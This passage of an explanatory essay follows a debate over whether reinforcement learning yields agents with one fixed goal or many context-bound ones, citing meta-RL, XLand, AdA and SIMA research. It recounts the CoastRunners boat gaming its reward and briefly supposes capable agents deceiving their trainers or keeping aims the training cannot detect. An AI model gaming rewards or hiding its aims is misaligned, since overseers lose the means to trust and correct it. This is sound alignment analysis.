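Ruthenis could accept the 4,000 calls and still argue that one goal lies behind them, because the agent arrived at each subgoal by reasoning about how to win. But an agent might patch the hull because a dry boat wins races or simply because the floor is wet, and it would make the same call and get the same score either way. Training can favor one motive over the other only when they lead to different actions. On a short course, for example, the boat might finish before the leak mattered, so an agent reasoning about how to win would save time by ignoring it. Ruthenis's argument therefore works only if training includes many such cases and the habit of patching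 whenever the floor is wet is too crude to acquire an exception for short courses.

The commenter also doubted that an agent would learn to begin every episode by reasoning about how to win. An inexperienced agent in an unfamiliar environment will be terrible at that, and random exploration might earn more reward. Training would then favour agents that explore first and reason about winning only in situations where that has worked before, so the habit of thinking about winning would also depend on context.

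### Where the subgoals come from

If the generator accepts any subgoal, the dispute is then about the component that supplies its subgoals. Ruthenis imagined an agent that has trained on thousands of games and can win at a completely unfamiliar one. The agent first explores the new game and builds a model of it. A "goal generator" then uses the model to produce a goal, and pursuing that goal tends to win the game. For familiar games, the goal generator might only be looking up a memorised answer. If it also works on new games, Ruthenis argued, it must contain some general representation of winning, or of something close to winning, from which it derives the local goal.

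For example, an agent in an unfamiliar shooting game might first learn about the space, the characters and the weapons. It might then reduce the game to an abstract zero-sum contest, recognise the type of contest, choose a strategy, and translate that strategy into movements and shots.

The commenter found this plausible but thought that the goal generator looked exactly like a collection of shards. The generator uses the agent's current picture of the world to propose goals, based on what earned rewards in similar situations. An agent that sees armed characters in red and blue may suspect a team game and tentatively start shooting at the other colour, without needing a unified idea of winning.

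A general concept of winning would also not help much in a game unlike the others. A game might look like a shooter but reward players for standing still for thirty seconds, or for piling up all the guns and setting fire to them. An agent with a general concept of winning could not predict this. It would have to try things and see what earned a reward, which an agent with only contextual goals can do too.

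Ruthenis saw no practical difference between a stored correlate of winning and a set of learned cues that reliably lead to winning, and for predicting the score in ordinary games there may be none. The commenter saw a difference in what the agent would do on learning something new about itself. Suppose an agent learns that all its contextual goals have winning in common. If winning is its fixed goal, it can use that information to choose better local goals, but if it has only the local goals, it has no particular reason to trade them for winning. Its shards might not even settle on a way to combine into one policy, in which case they would stay as they were.

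### Reward in a rich environment

Some prominent researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, hold a view between the two. In *Reward is enough*, David Silver, Satinder Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving to maximise an agent's reward in its environment. A squirrel that acts to reduce its hunger has to recognise and handle good nuts, choose and remember hiding places, and mislead other squirrels about where the nuts are. Nobody needs to set a separate objective for perception, memory or social skill, because a complex world makes each of these useful for getting food.

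The reward could be almost trivial. In another of their examples, an agent gets one point for every round pebble it collects. To do this well, it might have to learn about tides, use tools and vehicles, persuade people to help, and develop new technology for collecting pebbles. This supports the commenter's view of the reward function, because the range of skills comes from the difficulty and variety of the world. The rule "one point per pebble" contains almost none of the information needed to acquire those skills.

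But every ability in the pebble example serves one quantity. Silver and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because a single objective explains both why each ability exists and how the abilities fit together. This is close to Ruthenis's picture of a general generator that an agent uses for one purpose.

However, Silver and colleagues argued that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence, while Ruthenis needed to show that training *must* direct the generator towards one goal. A pebble collector that became generally intelligent would show that one target can work, but not whether an agent with many targets could do as well. Its success also wouldn't show what it wanted. It might collect pebbles superbly because it loves pebbles, or because it has separate likings for beaches, machinery and full boxes. Silver and colleagues also offered no guarantee about how much experience an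 agent would need, so we can't tell from their hypothesis whether a pebble reward would work in any practical amount of time.

Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) applied similar ideas to current systems in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argued that learning from human-written data was approaching its limits and that agents would increasingly learn from their own interactions. One of their examples was AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving mathematical theorems, which began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. They also argued that agents would have long, continuous streams of experience, perhaps lasting years, instead of short, separate conversations. Such streams are much closer to what the commenter had in mind than a boat race that resets at the end.

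Silver and Sutton kept reward but made it more varied by basing it on things an agent can measure in the world, such as heart rates, exam results and carbon dioxide levels. An agent helping a user get fitter might be rewarded based on heart rate, sleep and steps walked, and one helping a user learn Spanish based on exam results. A separate network would choose and combine the measurements, and the user's feedback would correct it over time. The lower level has many changing rewards, which fits the rich-world claim, while the upper level has one lasting aim, the user's satisfaction, which fits Ruthenis's view. The design doesn't settle whether the agent would end up caring about the measurements, the satisfaction, or neither.

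In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Peter Vamplew, Benjamin Smith and colleagues criticised the earlier paper. They argued that a scalar reward, which is a single number, can't account for some aspects of intelligence in animals or machines, and that agents should have several separate rewards. If the boat agent's score is 70% speed and 30% safety, the programmers have fixed the trade-off before training starts. An agent that learns about speed and safety separately can change the balance when a storm comes or its owner's priorities change, without relearning everything. Vamplew and colleagues also thought that maximising one number carried an unacceptable risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour. If they are right, designers have practical reasons to avoid the kind of training that Ruthenis thought AGI would require.

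Steven Byrnes (2021), who researches how brain-like AI might work, gave a different reason for using more than one reward in *Reward Is Not Enough*, a LessWrong post. Byrnes imagined designing the brain of a bird that has to learn to sing. If good singing is rewarding, a bird that sings badly will find practice unrewarding and leave to look for food, even though it most needs to practise. If practice is instead more rewarding the worse the song sounds, the bird will learn to sing badly. The solution is to give two parts of the brain different signals. One part decides when to practise, and the other uses how good the song sounds to learn to sing.

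The bird is a fairly concrete example of the commenter's division of labour, because the part that learns the skill has a different target from the part that decides when to use it. It doesn't fully answer Ruthenis, since evolution built both signals because singing helps birds reproduce. But it shows that a single outer criterion can favour an agent whose parts learn by different standards.

### Where the exchange stood

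Late in the thread, the commenter thought Ruthenis was defending a noticeably different claim from the one in the original post, and listed four ways it had narrowed.

First, it seemed to the commenter that Ruthenis was now predicting how agents would behave in situations like those in training, and no longer predicting that they would have the structure of wrapper-minds. Ruthenis didn't accept this, because the argument had always been from behaviour to the structures that could produce it. The commenter still thought that a step was missing. The machinery that recalls how similar games were won, makes deductions and keeps the agent alive could work just as well under a different form of top-level control. Predicting which form training will produce would take more, such as evidence that gradient descent finds wrapper-minds more easily than the alternatives.

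The second change added a condition. The post had said that training would move agents towards the rewarded goal, but in the thread Ruthenis said that an agent would either move towards it or stop becoming more capable. The commenter later listed this as a change, and Ruthenis didn't dispute the description. The condition makes the claim harder to test, since a weak agent with a distant goal no longer counts against it. Refuting the claim would require an agent that became highly capable while its goal was still far from G, and before it could deceive its trainers.

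The commenter also noted that the post had named R itself as the agent's supposed target, but that the target had since become a natural interpretation of the purpose behind R. Ruthenis had already said that this was the intended meaning, and thought the difference mattered little because R and G are usually close correlates. The commenter thought it mattered a lot. An agent can bring its desires and rewards into line by changing either what it wants or where it goes. If the boat agent loves speed and can choose its courses, it may stick to straight ones, where the fastest boat always wins. This raises its score without making it care more about winning.

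Something similar often happens with image generators trained to fool a second network that detects fakes. The generator may produce only the few kinds of picture it already fakes well, instead of learning to produce every kind convincingly. This failure is called mode collapse. The commenter expected the same pattern wherever an agent's own choices determine what it is graded on.

The last of the four changes limited the argument to training in which only rewards at the end of episodes change the weights. Ruthenis accepted this as a real difference from the original position. It may be the most damaging change, because the commenter didn't expect such training to produce sophisticated agents. If the commenter is right, the narrowed claim covers only agents that will never become AGI, but Ruthenis's argument would again be much stronger if such training turns out to be enough.

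The commenter didn't disagree much with the narrowed claims, and was somewhat sceptical of most of them but open to persuasion. The remaining disagreement was largely about timing. The commenter expected any context-independent values to appear rather late in an agent's development, when it might already be able to direct its own learning, and wasn't sure whether the outer optimiser would instil its goal before then. Ruthenis expected a long period in which the outer optimiser still controlled the agent's learning, but planned to read more about methods that change the weights between rewards before judging how much they would shorten that period.

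## When learning pays, and what many-task training has produced

Learning takes time that an agent could spend on what it already does well, so it isn't always worth the cost. Suppose an agent gets ten pulls in each episode and can choose between two levers. The familiar lever pays 0.5 a pull. The new lever has a 0.4 chance of paying 1 every time and a 0.6 chance of paying nothing for the whole episode. On average, three simple policies earn:

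- never try the new lever: 10 × 0.5 = 5
- always pull the new lever: 0.4 × 10 = 4
- try it once, then keep whichever lever is better: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0 + 9 × 0.5) = 6.7

The new lever is the worse bet on any single pull. With ten pulls, though, it is worth trying whenever its chance of being good is better than one in eleven, because a bad result loses half a point only once, while a good one gains half a point on every pull.

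If the agent has only one pull, trying the new lever earns 0.4 on average and the familiar lever earns 0.5, so exploring is worse. And if the new lever gave 1 in every episode, an agent that always pulled it would earn 10, and learning would add nothing. The outer optimiser could build that habit into the weights.

So learning within an episode is useful under two conditions. The best action has to vary between episodes, and enough of the episode has to remain for the agent to use what it learns. Variation that doesn't change the best action doesn't make learning useful. For example, if the new lever yielded 0.6 in some episodes and 0.9 in others, the agent should always pull it, whichever episode it is in.

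Ruthenis's argument for a heuristics generator started from the premise that memory is limited. The lever agent can easily store both responses, "stay with the new lever" and "go back to the old one", but more storage would not help it identify which episode it is in. Variety can therefore make learning necessary even for an agent with unlimited memory.

The sum comes to 6.7 whether the payoff is race points, sugar water or minutes with a dry hull. To that extent, the commenter was right that learning helps an agent get whatever it is after. But the sum gives the value of learning to an agent that already cares about the payoff, and doesn't explain how the agent came to try new levers.

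### A slow learner that builds a fast one

The lever puzzle is a small Bayes-adaptive decision problem. In such a problem, an agent faces one of several possible environments and knows how likely each one is, but not which one it has. It holds a belief *b*, which gives a probability to each possibility, and it revises *b* after every result. With *n* actions left, the best it can expect is:

value(*b*, *n*) = the highest, over all actions, of [expected payoff now + expected value(*b*′, *n* − 1)]

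Here *b*′ is the agent's belief after it sees the action's result. On the first of ten pulls, choosing the familiar lever is worth 0.5 now and 6.0 over the remaining nine, 6.5 in total, while choosing the new lever is worth 6.7. Waiting one pull before trying the new lever lowers the total by 0.2. Because *b*′ appears in the formula, information has a value of its own, and an action with a low immediate reward may still be the best choice.

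Solving the formula exactly is usually impractical. But *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) explains that ordinary training can produce an approximate solution if the network is flexible enough and the optimiser finds the best weights. Two groups described versions of this method, called meta-reinforcement learning, in November 2016.

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained a network on a whole family of problems. Their procedure repeats four steps:

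1. Draw a problem at random from the family.
2. Let the network play several episodes of that problem. At each step, it receives its last action, the reward that followed and a signal if the episode has ended. Its activations carry over from one episode to the next.
3. Add up the reward from all these episodes, and adjust the weights to make the total higher.
4. Clear the activations and draw another problem.

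The network's weights change slowly over many problems, while its activations change quickly within each one. Different problems call for different actions, so to score well the network has to infer from its inputs which problem it faces. Training includes no separate reward for exploration. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that adding up reward over several episodes already makes it worthwhile to explore early.

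Duan and colleagues tested the network on levers that each gave a reward of 1 with a hidden probability and otherwise gave nothing. With ten levers and a hundred pulls, random play scored 49.9 on average, the trained network 83.5, and the Gittins index, a mathematical rule that is optimal for a closely related problem, 82.8. With fifty levers and five hundred pulls, the network did worse than the Gittins index, scoring 438.9 against 463.7. A network of the same design learned to match the Gittins index by imitating it, so the design could represent a better strategy than the slow outer training had found.

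Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a small network on 20,000 episodes with two levers and then froze its weights. The network could still learn about new pairs of levers, and it did better than two standard algorithms designed for the purpose. When they removed the input that carried the last reward, it did no better than chance. They also found that the network's way of learning was fitted to the problems it had trained on. For example, a network trained on pairs of levers whose chances of reward always summed to one could use each pull to learn about both levers.

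The outer reward still has two roles in these experiments. It determines which changes to the weights are kept, so the fast learner exists only because it raised the total reward, as Ruthenis's step 5 predicts. The reward is also an input, which the fast learner depends on to measure its performance. Wang and colleagues' network could not have taught itself to keep a hull dry if the reward input had not depended on whether the hull was dry.

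However, the right lever changed during training, and only the meaning of the reward input stayed the same. The set-up closely resembles the commenter's "training days", with a number unrelated to human values in place of the rat's sugar water. The scores can't show whether a network trained on that number comes to want a high number or just has a good method for choosing levers.

### How much variety it takes

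A network can also do well in training by memorising. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) measured how many different levels it takes to prevent this. In its game, CoinRun, a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the attempt, and only the coin gives reward.

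They trained separate agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels, and one on an effectively unlimited supply, then tested them all on new levels. With 100 levels, an agent solved 99% of those it had practised on but only 67% of new ones. The researchers repeated the experiment with random mazes in which the agent sees only a small patch around itself. The percentages of levels solved were:

| Training levels | CoinRun, practised | CoinRun, new | Mazes, practised | Mazes, new |
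|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

The CoinRun agent had no memory of earlier moments in a level, so its results show how well a fixed set of reactions transfers to new levels. The maze agent had to explore and remember where it had been, which is closer to what a heuristics generator does. It needed roughly eight times as many training levels to solve 97% of new ones. Part of the difference may come from its type of memory, which Cobbe and colleagues suspected was poorly suited to the task.

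Variety eventually improved performance even on the levels agents trained on. In a harder version of CoinRun, with many coins on scattered platforms, agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 points on those same levels. With 1,600 levels the average dropped to 10.4, presumably because there were too many to memorise. With unlimited levels and the same amount of training, it rose to 16.0. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that an agent with more levels is more likely to learn skills that work across all of them.

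The reward was equally simple however many levels there were, and collecting coins in a game isn't a proxy for anything people value. So transferable skill came from the variety of the levels, as the commenter would expect. But every level rewarded the same thing, so the experiment can't show whether a single target was necessary. The scores also don't show whether the agent was trying to reach the coin or the right-hand end of the level.

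Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, looked for the point at which in-context learning stops being recall. They used a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, and gave it arithmetic puzzles of this form:

*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₈*x*₈ + noise

The eight numbers *w* define the task and are hidden from the network. The network receives up to sixteen examples of *x* with the matching *y*, and must predict *y* for each new *x*. The researchers varied how many sets of hidden numbers appeared in training, then tested the network on sets not used in training.

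With up to about 64 tasks, the network made predictions as if the hidden numbers had to be one of the sets it had been trained on. With many more tasks, it behaved like ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any set. The threshold lay between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, or roughly 16,000 to 33,000. Training on more examples of the same tasks made the network worse at new tasks below that threshold and better at them above it.

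Part of this evidence supports Ruthenis's argument about limited memory. A smaller network crossed over at only 2,000 to 4,000 tasks, as we'd expect if it ran out of memory sooner. But limited memory doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Raventós and colleagues built a blurred version of the recall method to imitate a network that remembers its tasks imprecisely, and the real network still did better than this imitation on new tasks.

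The network learned the general method even though recall would have produced a lower training error. This is a difficulty for any argument that predicts the result of training by asking what would score best, including the first version of Ruthenis's argument. The objective was accurate prediction, with no reward and no connection to anyone's values. The network also took no actions, so the experiment covers only the use of evidence, not the decision to look for it.

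### XLand and the Adaptive Agent

CoinRun varied the levels but kept one goal. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) also varied the goals, using XLand, a simulated three-dimensional space with ramps, platforms, coloured objects and up to three players. A computer generates the layouts and the goals. Typical goals are to put the black pyramid near the yellow sphere, or to see an opponent without being seen. The final agent trained on about 700,000 games.

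An agent receives a description of its goal and one point for every time step at which the goal holds, up to 900 points in a two-minute episode. It doesn't see the points, so it has to judge from what it observes whether it has succeeded.

This variety was not enough by itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed mixture of tasks failed because most random tasks were too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. The researchers added a filter that tested each proposed task and kept it only if the agent reliably beat random play but rarely scored well. In one comparison, removing the filter lowered the agent's score on its weaker tasks by about 65%.

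The researchers also changed the reward for the first two of five generations of agents. Under the ordinary reward, an agent that can't see its score takes a risk whenever it moves something, since it may undo a goal that is already met. So they rewarded the early agents for making the goal true, then for making it false again, and so on, which taught them to change their surroundings. By the end of the second generation, the best agent earned some reward on 91% of test tasks, though often little. Later generations used the ordinary reward. The final agent earned some reward on every test task that a person could have completed, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that it had never played.

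Some of its behaviour looks like the work of a heuristics generator. In one test, it had to place a purple cube near a black one and a yellow one while keeping the black and yellow cubes apart. It pushed the cubes together, looked at them, and rearranged them for most of a minute until it found a line with purple in the middle, then stopped. In another test, its target was on a high floor with no ramp, which could never happen in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the edge, froze the slab in place and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues note that the throwing may have been a general habit of moving things around when stuck rather than a search for a ramp.

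XLand rewarded agents for things people don't care about, such as whether a pyramid was near a sphere, so its rewards were no more a proxy for human values than the rat's sugar water was. But every task in the later generations rewarded the agent for making its stated goal true. The single aim "do what the goal description says" would fit all of these tasks, and so would a large collection of responses to particular descriptions.

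The rich-world claim also needs correcting, because Stooke and colleagues had to keep adjusting the difficulty of the tasks and encourage exploration at the start. They didn't tailor the environment to each part of generating heuristics, but the agent still needed something like a teacher, which selected tasks by how hard the agent found them rather than by what the tasks were for.

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team combined XLand with meta-reinforcement learning and added rules for what happens when objects touch. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish on contact and leave a purple cube. Some tasks hide these rules, so the agent has to experiment. It gets between one and six attempts at a task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets between attempts, but the agent keeps its memory. This design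 therefore meets both conditions from the lever example, because the rules change from task to task and later attempts give the agent time to use what it has learned.

The agent, called AdA, again received a goal and earned reward only while the goal held, but it could now also see its last reward. Given more attempts, it did better on over 80% of a thousand new tasks, and it kept improving for up to thirteen attempts although it had never had more than six in training. With only one attempt, it did as well as an agent trained solely on single attempts, so learning to learn had not hurt its performance there. On thirty tasks that the researchers designed by hand, AdA improved about as quickly as human players, some of whom complained that the game lagged.

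The team also found that a pool of 25 billion training tasks gave better results than one of 200 million, especially for larger networks and on the tasks where agents did worst. Choosing tasks at the edge of the agent's ability again worked far better than choosing at random. The design of the network also mattered. A plain recurrent network, the older kind of network with memory, failed to adapt in this world however varied the tasks were.

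AdA's failures suggest that its abilities came from the situations it met in training. People could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA couldn't. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand. Like the lever players, AdA had learned a way of learning that suited its own world, which contains far less than the one in which people solve problems.

### What skill at many goals requires

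Richens and colleagues' *General agents contain world models* proves that agents given their goals from outside, as XLand's are, need a world model to handle many multi-step goals well. The theorem assumes that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. It also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that an action taken in a given state always has the same chances of leading to each result.

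A goal such as "fetch the tar, patch the leak, reach the buoy" has three steps, or a depth of 3. For every goal up to some depth *n*, the agent must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. An observer who knows only how the agent responds to goals can then estimate *P*, the probability that a particular action has a particular result, with an error of at most:

√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

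Suppose a tar patch holds half the time, and the agent succeeds at least 80% as often as the best possible agent. The observer's estimate of how often the patch holds will be within 16 percentage points of the truth if the agent can handle goals with 26 steps, and within 8 if it can handle goals with 101. An agent that often fails must still have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

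The proof uses either-or choices. The observer tells the agent to begin by turning left if it will aim for the patch to hold at most 30 times in the next 100 attempts, and right if it will aim for more than 30. A competent agent picks whichever is likelier. The observer then offers the same choice with 31, 32 and so on. If the agent switches from right to left at about 70, the observer can infer that the patch holds about 70% of the time.

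Real agents do very well at some goals and very badly at others, which violates the theorem's assumption. Richens and colleagues therefore also tested the method on such agents, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Although these agents failed completely at some goals, the recovered models were accurate on average and improved with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* reduces the competence the proof requires. The set of goals it needs grows exponentially with depth, whereas the set covered by the original theorem grows doubly exponentially.

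Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can behave perfectly while its choices reveal nothing about the environment's probabilities. As with the lever, knowledge helps an agent only if it has time to use it.

The theorem supports the commenter's view that an agent competent at many subgoals also has general knowledge, whatever the subgoals are. Its mathematics includes no reward function.

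But the theorem can't be used to determine what goals an agent has, because a wrapper-mind that passes subgoals to its heuristics generator and a bundle of shards that does the same would both satisfy it. Richens and colleagues also say they prove only that the model exists, not that the agent plans with it.

The theorem doesn't show that an agent needs in-context learning either. The environment in the theorem never changes, so an agent could learn everything in training and nothing afterwards. Richens and a co-author had shown in earlier work that an agent needs additional knowledge about causes to cope with changes in the environment itself.

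### Game-playing agents since AdA

AdA began with random weights and learned from reward, but most of its successors begin by copying people. Google DeepMind's SIMA learned from recordings of people playing video games, with descriptions of what they were doing, and could follow about 600 short instructions such as "climb the ladder". According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI that can play Goat Simulator is a step toward more* (2024), a version trained on many games did better than one trained on a single game, because the games shared concepts. It also played much worse without instructions. This suggests that the agent, whose training had rewarded no outcomes, had skill but not much of a goal.

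*NitroGen* (2026) took imitation further, training a model on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. When the model was adapted to an unfamiliar game, its success rate was up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of a model trained from scratch. The players in the videos were pursuing goals, but the model was trained only to predict which buttons they pressed. Any general skill such an agent acquires therefore did not develop by earning reward in the way Ruthenis's steps 2 to 5 describe.

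Reward still adds a good deal to what imitation provides. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports an agent that completed 34% and 48% of the milestones in two side quests it hadn't trained on, and 80% and 84% after reinforcement learning on other tasks. According to the survey, however, these were new tasks in a familiar game, and playing an unfamiliar game is a separate test. Variety also helps outside games. *GameWorld* (2026) describes WebGym, a project that expanded training to 300,000 realistic web tasks and found that more diverse environments improved performance in unfamiliar ones.

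The source of an agent's abilities is now harder to identify. XLand's agents started with no knowledge, whereas a current agent may have read walkthroughs of the game it is playing. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) argues that success at popular games such as *Pokémon Red* therefore does not show whether agents can acquire skills through their own experience alone. To test this, it provides 500 tasks in ten Game Boy games, including games the agent first encounters during the test.

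*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) introduces ORBIT, the direct descendant of Duan and colleagues' method. ORBIT trains a language model on several episodes each of games such as Minesweeper and blackjack, and tests it on others such as Mastermind and mazes. The objective is again the total reward over all the episodes of a game. The games differ so much that a strategy for one is of little use in another, so the model has to work out each new game as it plays.

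SIMA 2's training comes closest to the commenter's rich world. The agent (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, *SIMA 2*, 2025) is a version of the Gemini language model trained mostly on human play in a range of three-dimensional games. It sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse. The team tested it in games it had never played, including the Viking survival game *ASKA*, and in photorealistic worlds that another system, Genie 3, generated on request. It closed much of the gap between its predecessor and human players, and could carry out useful tasks in the new worlds.

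Open worlds like these have no built-in score, so something has to set the agent's tasks and judge whether it succeeds. In SIMA 2's further training, one copy of Gemini proposes tasks and another judges the attempts, and the agent learns new skills in an unfamiliar world from the resulting rewards. No fixed rule defines success across all the tasks, which fits the rich-world claim. But the judge learned from human writing what counts as completing a task, so its rewards are more closely tied to what people would approve of than a coin or a pyramid is. In this respect, the newest agents are weaker evidence against Ruthenis than the older ones.

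The supply of worlds is growing too. Google DeepMind released Genie 4 in October 2026 and says its worlds could train agents such as SIMA. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* reports that a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in Genie 3, and that details can drift after that. Generated worlds can offer almost unlimited variation between episodes, but an agent doesn't yet have long to use what it learns in any one of them.

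## Whether an agent can improve at what training does not reward

Ruthenis's case for the single-goal claim depends on the premise that, for most of training, an agent can't get much better by its own standards, because only improvements that raise the reward will last. If that is wrong, an agent could develop general abilities while pursuing aims that nobody rewarded, and we could infer little about its goals from its abilities.

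### The boat in the lagoon

The researchers who trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners assumed that points for hitting targets would reflect how well it raced. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent instead circled in a lagoon, timing its turns to hit three targets each time they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. Even so, its average score was 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than it could have got by completing the course normally.

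DeepMind (2020) described the points for targets as a shaping reward, which is a reward for steps on the way to a goal. Shaping rewards make a goal easier to learn, but they can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based", which roughly means that the boat can't gain anything by returning to where it started. For example, if it earned a point for every metre it moved towards the finish and lost one for every metre it moved away, a full circle would earn nothing.

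The real boat became good at circling because circling earned points, so it isn't a case of improvement without reward. Ruthenis and the commenter therefore discussed an imagined version that rewards only winning. In this version, the agent has somehow come to care about artful loops and makes one before it heads for the finish. A win strengthens the habit of looping equally whether the loop was clumsy or elegant. Ruthenis expected the loops to change only by shrinking over many races until they disappeared, because shorter loops waste less time and the boat wins more often after making them.

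The commenter found the imagined agent odd because it is too naive to know about learning by trial and error, yet it has a concept of a loop, an idea of what makes one artful, and a desire to keep making better ones. Still, the example makes it easy to see what an agent would need in order to improve at an unrewarded skill.

### Practice within a race

In-context learning could make an agent's tenth loop in a race better than its first. Some of that improvement might outlast the race, because many training methods give more credit to actions that come shortly before the reward. If credit falls by a tenth for each loop further from the reward, the first of ten loops gets about 39% as much as the last. So when the agent loops and then wins, the update strengthens the good late loops more than the clumsy early ones. This works only if the agent eventually leaves the lagoon. The commenter agreed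 that if training changes the weights only on reward, an agent that circled forever would never improve from one episode to the next.

Ruthenis doubted that the agent would practise loops at all. By default, the circuit that produces loops detects the lagoon, steers left until the boat has completed a circle, then detects the lagoon again and does the same thing. To make the second loop better than the first, the agent would need a mechanism for learning within an episode, and nothing in the outer optimisation favours building one for loops.

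Even with that machinery, Ruthenis expected loops to fall behind. For each skill, we can measure how much the agent gains from practice:

gain within an episode = quality of the last attempt − quality of the first attempt

Ruthenis thought this gain would be at best roughly equal for the two skills, and probably larger for racing. Racing also improves between episodes, because whenever the boat wins unusually fast, training keeps some of what made it fast, while nothing similar selects for artful loops.

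Suppose an agent starts with 0 points in both racing and looping. Practice during each race adds 3 points to each skill, but the reset erases them. The update after each race adds 1 lasting point to racing and none to looping. After 50 races, the agent starts the next one with a racing skill of 50 and a looping skill of 0.

The commenter's reply was that practising is a skill too. An agent that learns a new bend quickly will win more races, so training has a reason to strengthen whatever makes practice effective. If the same ability also helps with loops, practice might come to add 8 points to both skills instead of 3:

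| Invented example | Racing, start of race | Racing, end of race | Loops, start of race | Loops, end of race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First race | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| After 50 races | 50 | 53 | 0 | 3 |
| After 50 races, with better practising | 50 | 58 | 0 | 8 |

The agent's loops have become more artful, although training never rewarded artfulness. The commenter didn't expect this in CoastRunners, where the agent's weights change only when a race ends, but thought it more likely in training that gives an agent several trials in a row without a reset, as meta-reinforcement learning does.

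An outer process can improve learning itself. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics (2025)* combined gradient descent with a genetic algorithm, which breeds new networks from the more successful ones. Networks passed on the weights they inherited, but not what they learned during training. The evolved networks learned significantly faster.

It is less certain that the agent would also learn loops faster. Ruthenis pointed out that training strengthens the machinery the agent uses to practise when it gets unusually good at racing within an episode, but not at looping. The machinery might therefore become specialised, as it did in Wang and colleagues' lever-pulling network. That network also relied on receiving its last reward as an input, whereas an agent practising loops has to judge them itself. The first XLand agents come closer to this because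 they never received their scores.

The lasting gains are still in racing, as Ruthenis predicted. How much this matters depends on how much practice adds. A head start of 50 points matters a lot when practice adds 8, but it would hardly matter if practice added 500. The head start would also matter less in the long streams of experience that Silver and Sutton proposed, where resets would be rare. Ruthenis claims that practice becomes effective enough to outweigh the head start only after the heuristics generator is well developed, and by then the outer optimiser will have had a long time to direct it towards winning.

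### Learning before the reward arrives

The numbers above assume that nothing changes the weights until the race is over. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, doesn't wait that long. The agent learns a value function, *V*, which estimates how much reward it can still expect from its current situation. After each step, it compares its old estimate with a slightly better-informed one:

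TD error = *r* + *γV*(new situation) − *V*(old situation)

Here *r* is the reward for that step, and *γ* is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent then corrects its old estimate:

new *V*(old situation) = *V*(old situation) + step size × TD error

Suppose the boat enters a narrow channel, where *V* is 40. It takes the inside line and comes out ahead of a rival, where *V* is 60, but hasn't received any reward yet. If *γ* is 0.9, the TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 60 − 40 = 14. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate for the channel rises to 41.4. In many systems the same error also adjusts the part of the network that chooses actions, so the boat becomes more likely to take the inside line next time. If it had hit a rock instead and come out where *V* is 20, the error would have been −22, and the agent would have learned from its mistake well before the end of the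 race.

This weakens Ruthenis's premise that only the outer optimiser can reinforce improvements for most of training. The designers write the rule for *r*, but the agent learns *V* from its own experience. The reward function generally can't take the agent's thoughts as input, because the network's internal signals are learned and their meaning may change. The value function can, so it can assign credit to a plan or an intention as soon as the agent forms it. If neat loops have often come before wins, *V* may be higher after a neat loop than after a clumsy one. TD errors will then reinforce neat loops, which a reward for winning could not do directly.

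Ruthenis and the commenter disagreed partly about where the agent ends and the training process begins. Ruthenis attributed a baby's moment-to-moment learning to its reward circuitry. The commenter used R only for the part of this circuitry that designers specify, and counted the value function separately. If the outer optimiser includes the value function, Ruthenis's premise remains true, but "outer-approved values" then include judgements that the agent learned and no designer chose.

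Those judgements still depend on rewards in the long run. Suppose a few lucky wins have led *V* to overrate neat loops by 20 points. If the agent's other estimates are accurate, each further loop removes a tenth of the error, leaving 18 points after one loop and about 2.4 after twenty. The extra reinforcement fades unless neat loops do lead to wins. So TD learning can improve an unrewarded skill for a while, but not indefinitely if the agent keeps updating *V* on new evidence.

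The commenter also thought that an agent might develop something like intentions without any reward. A network that only predicts what it will see next has to take its own actions into account, so representing what it is about to do would improve its predictions. When the result differs from that representation, training corrects the mismatch. The agent would then be improving by an internal standard, and the outer optimiser would have no clear way to detect what the agent had intended. The suggestion is plausible, but the commenter offered no experiment to support it.

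### Agents that choose their own lessons

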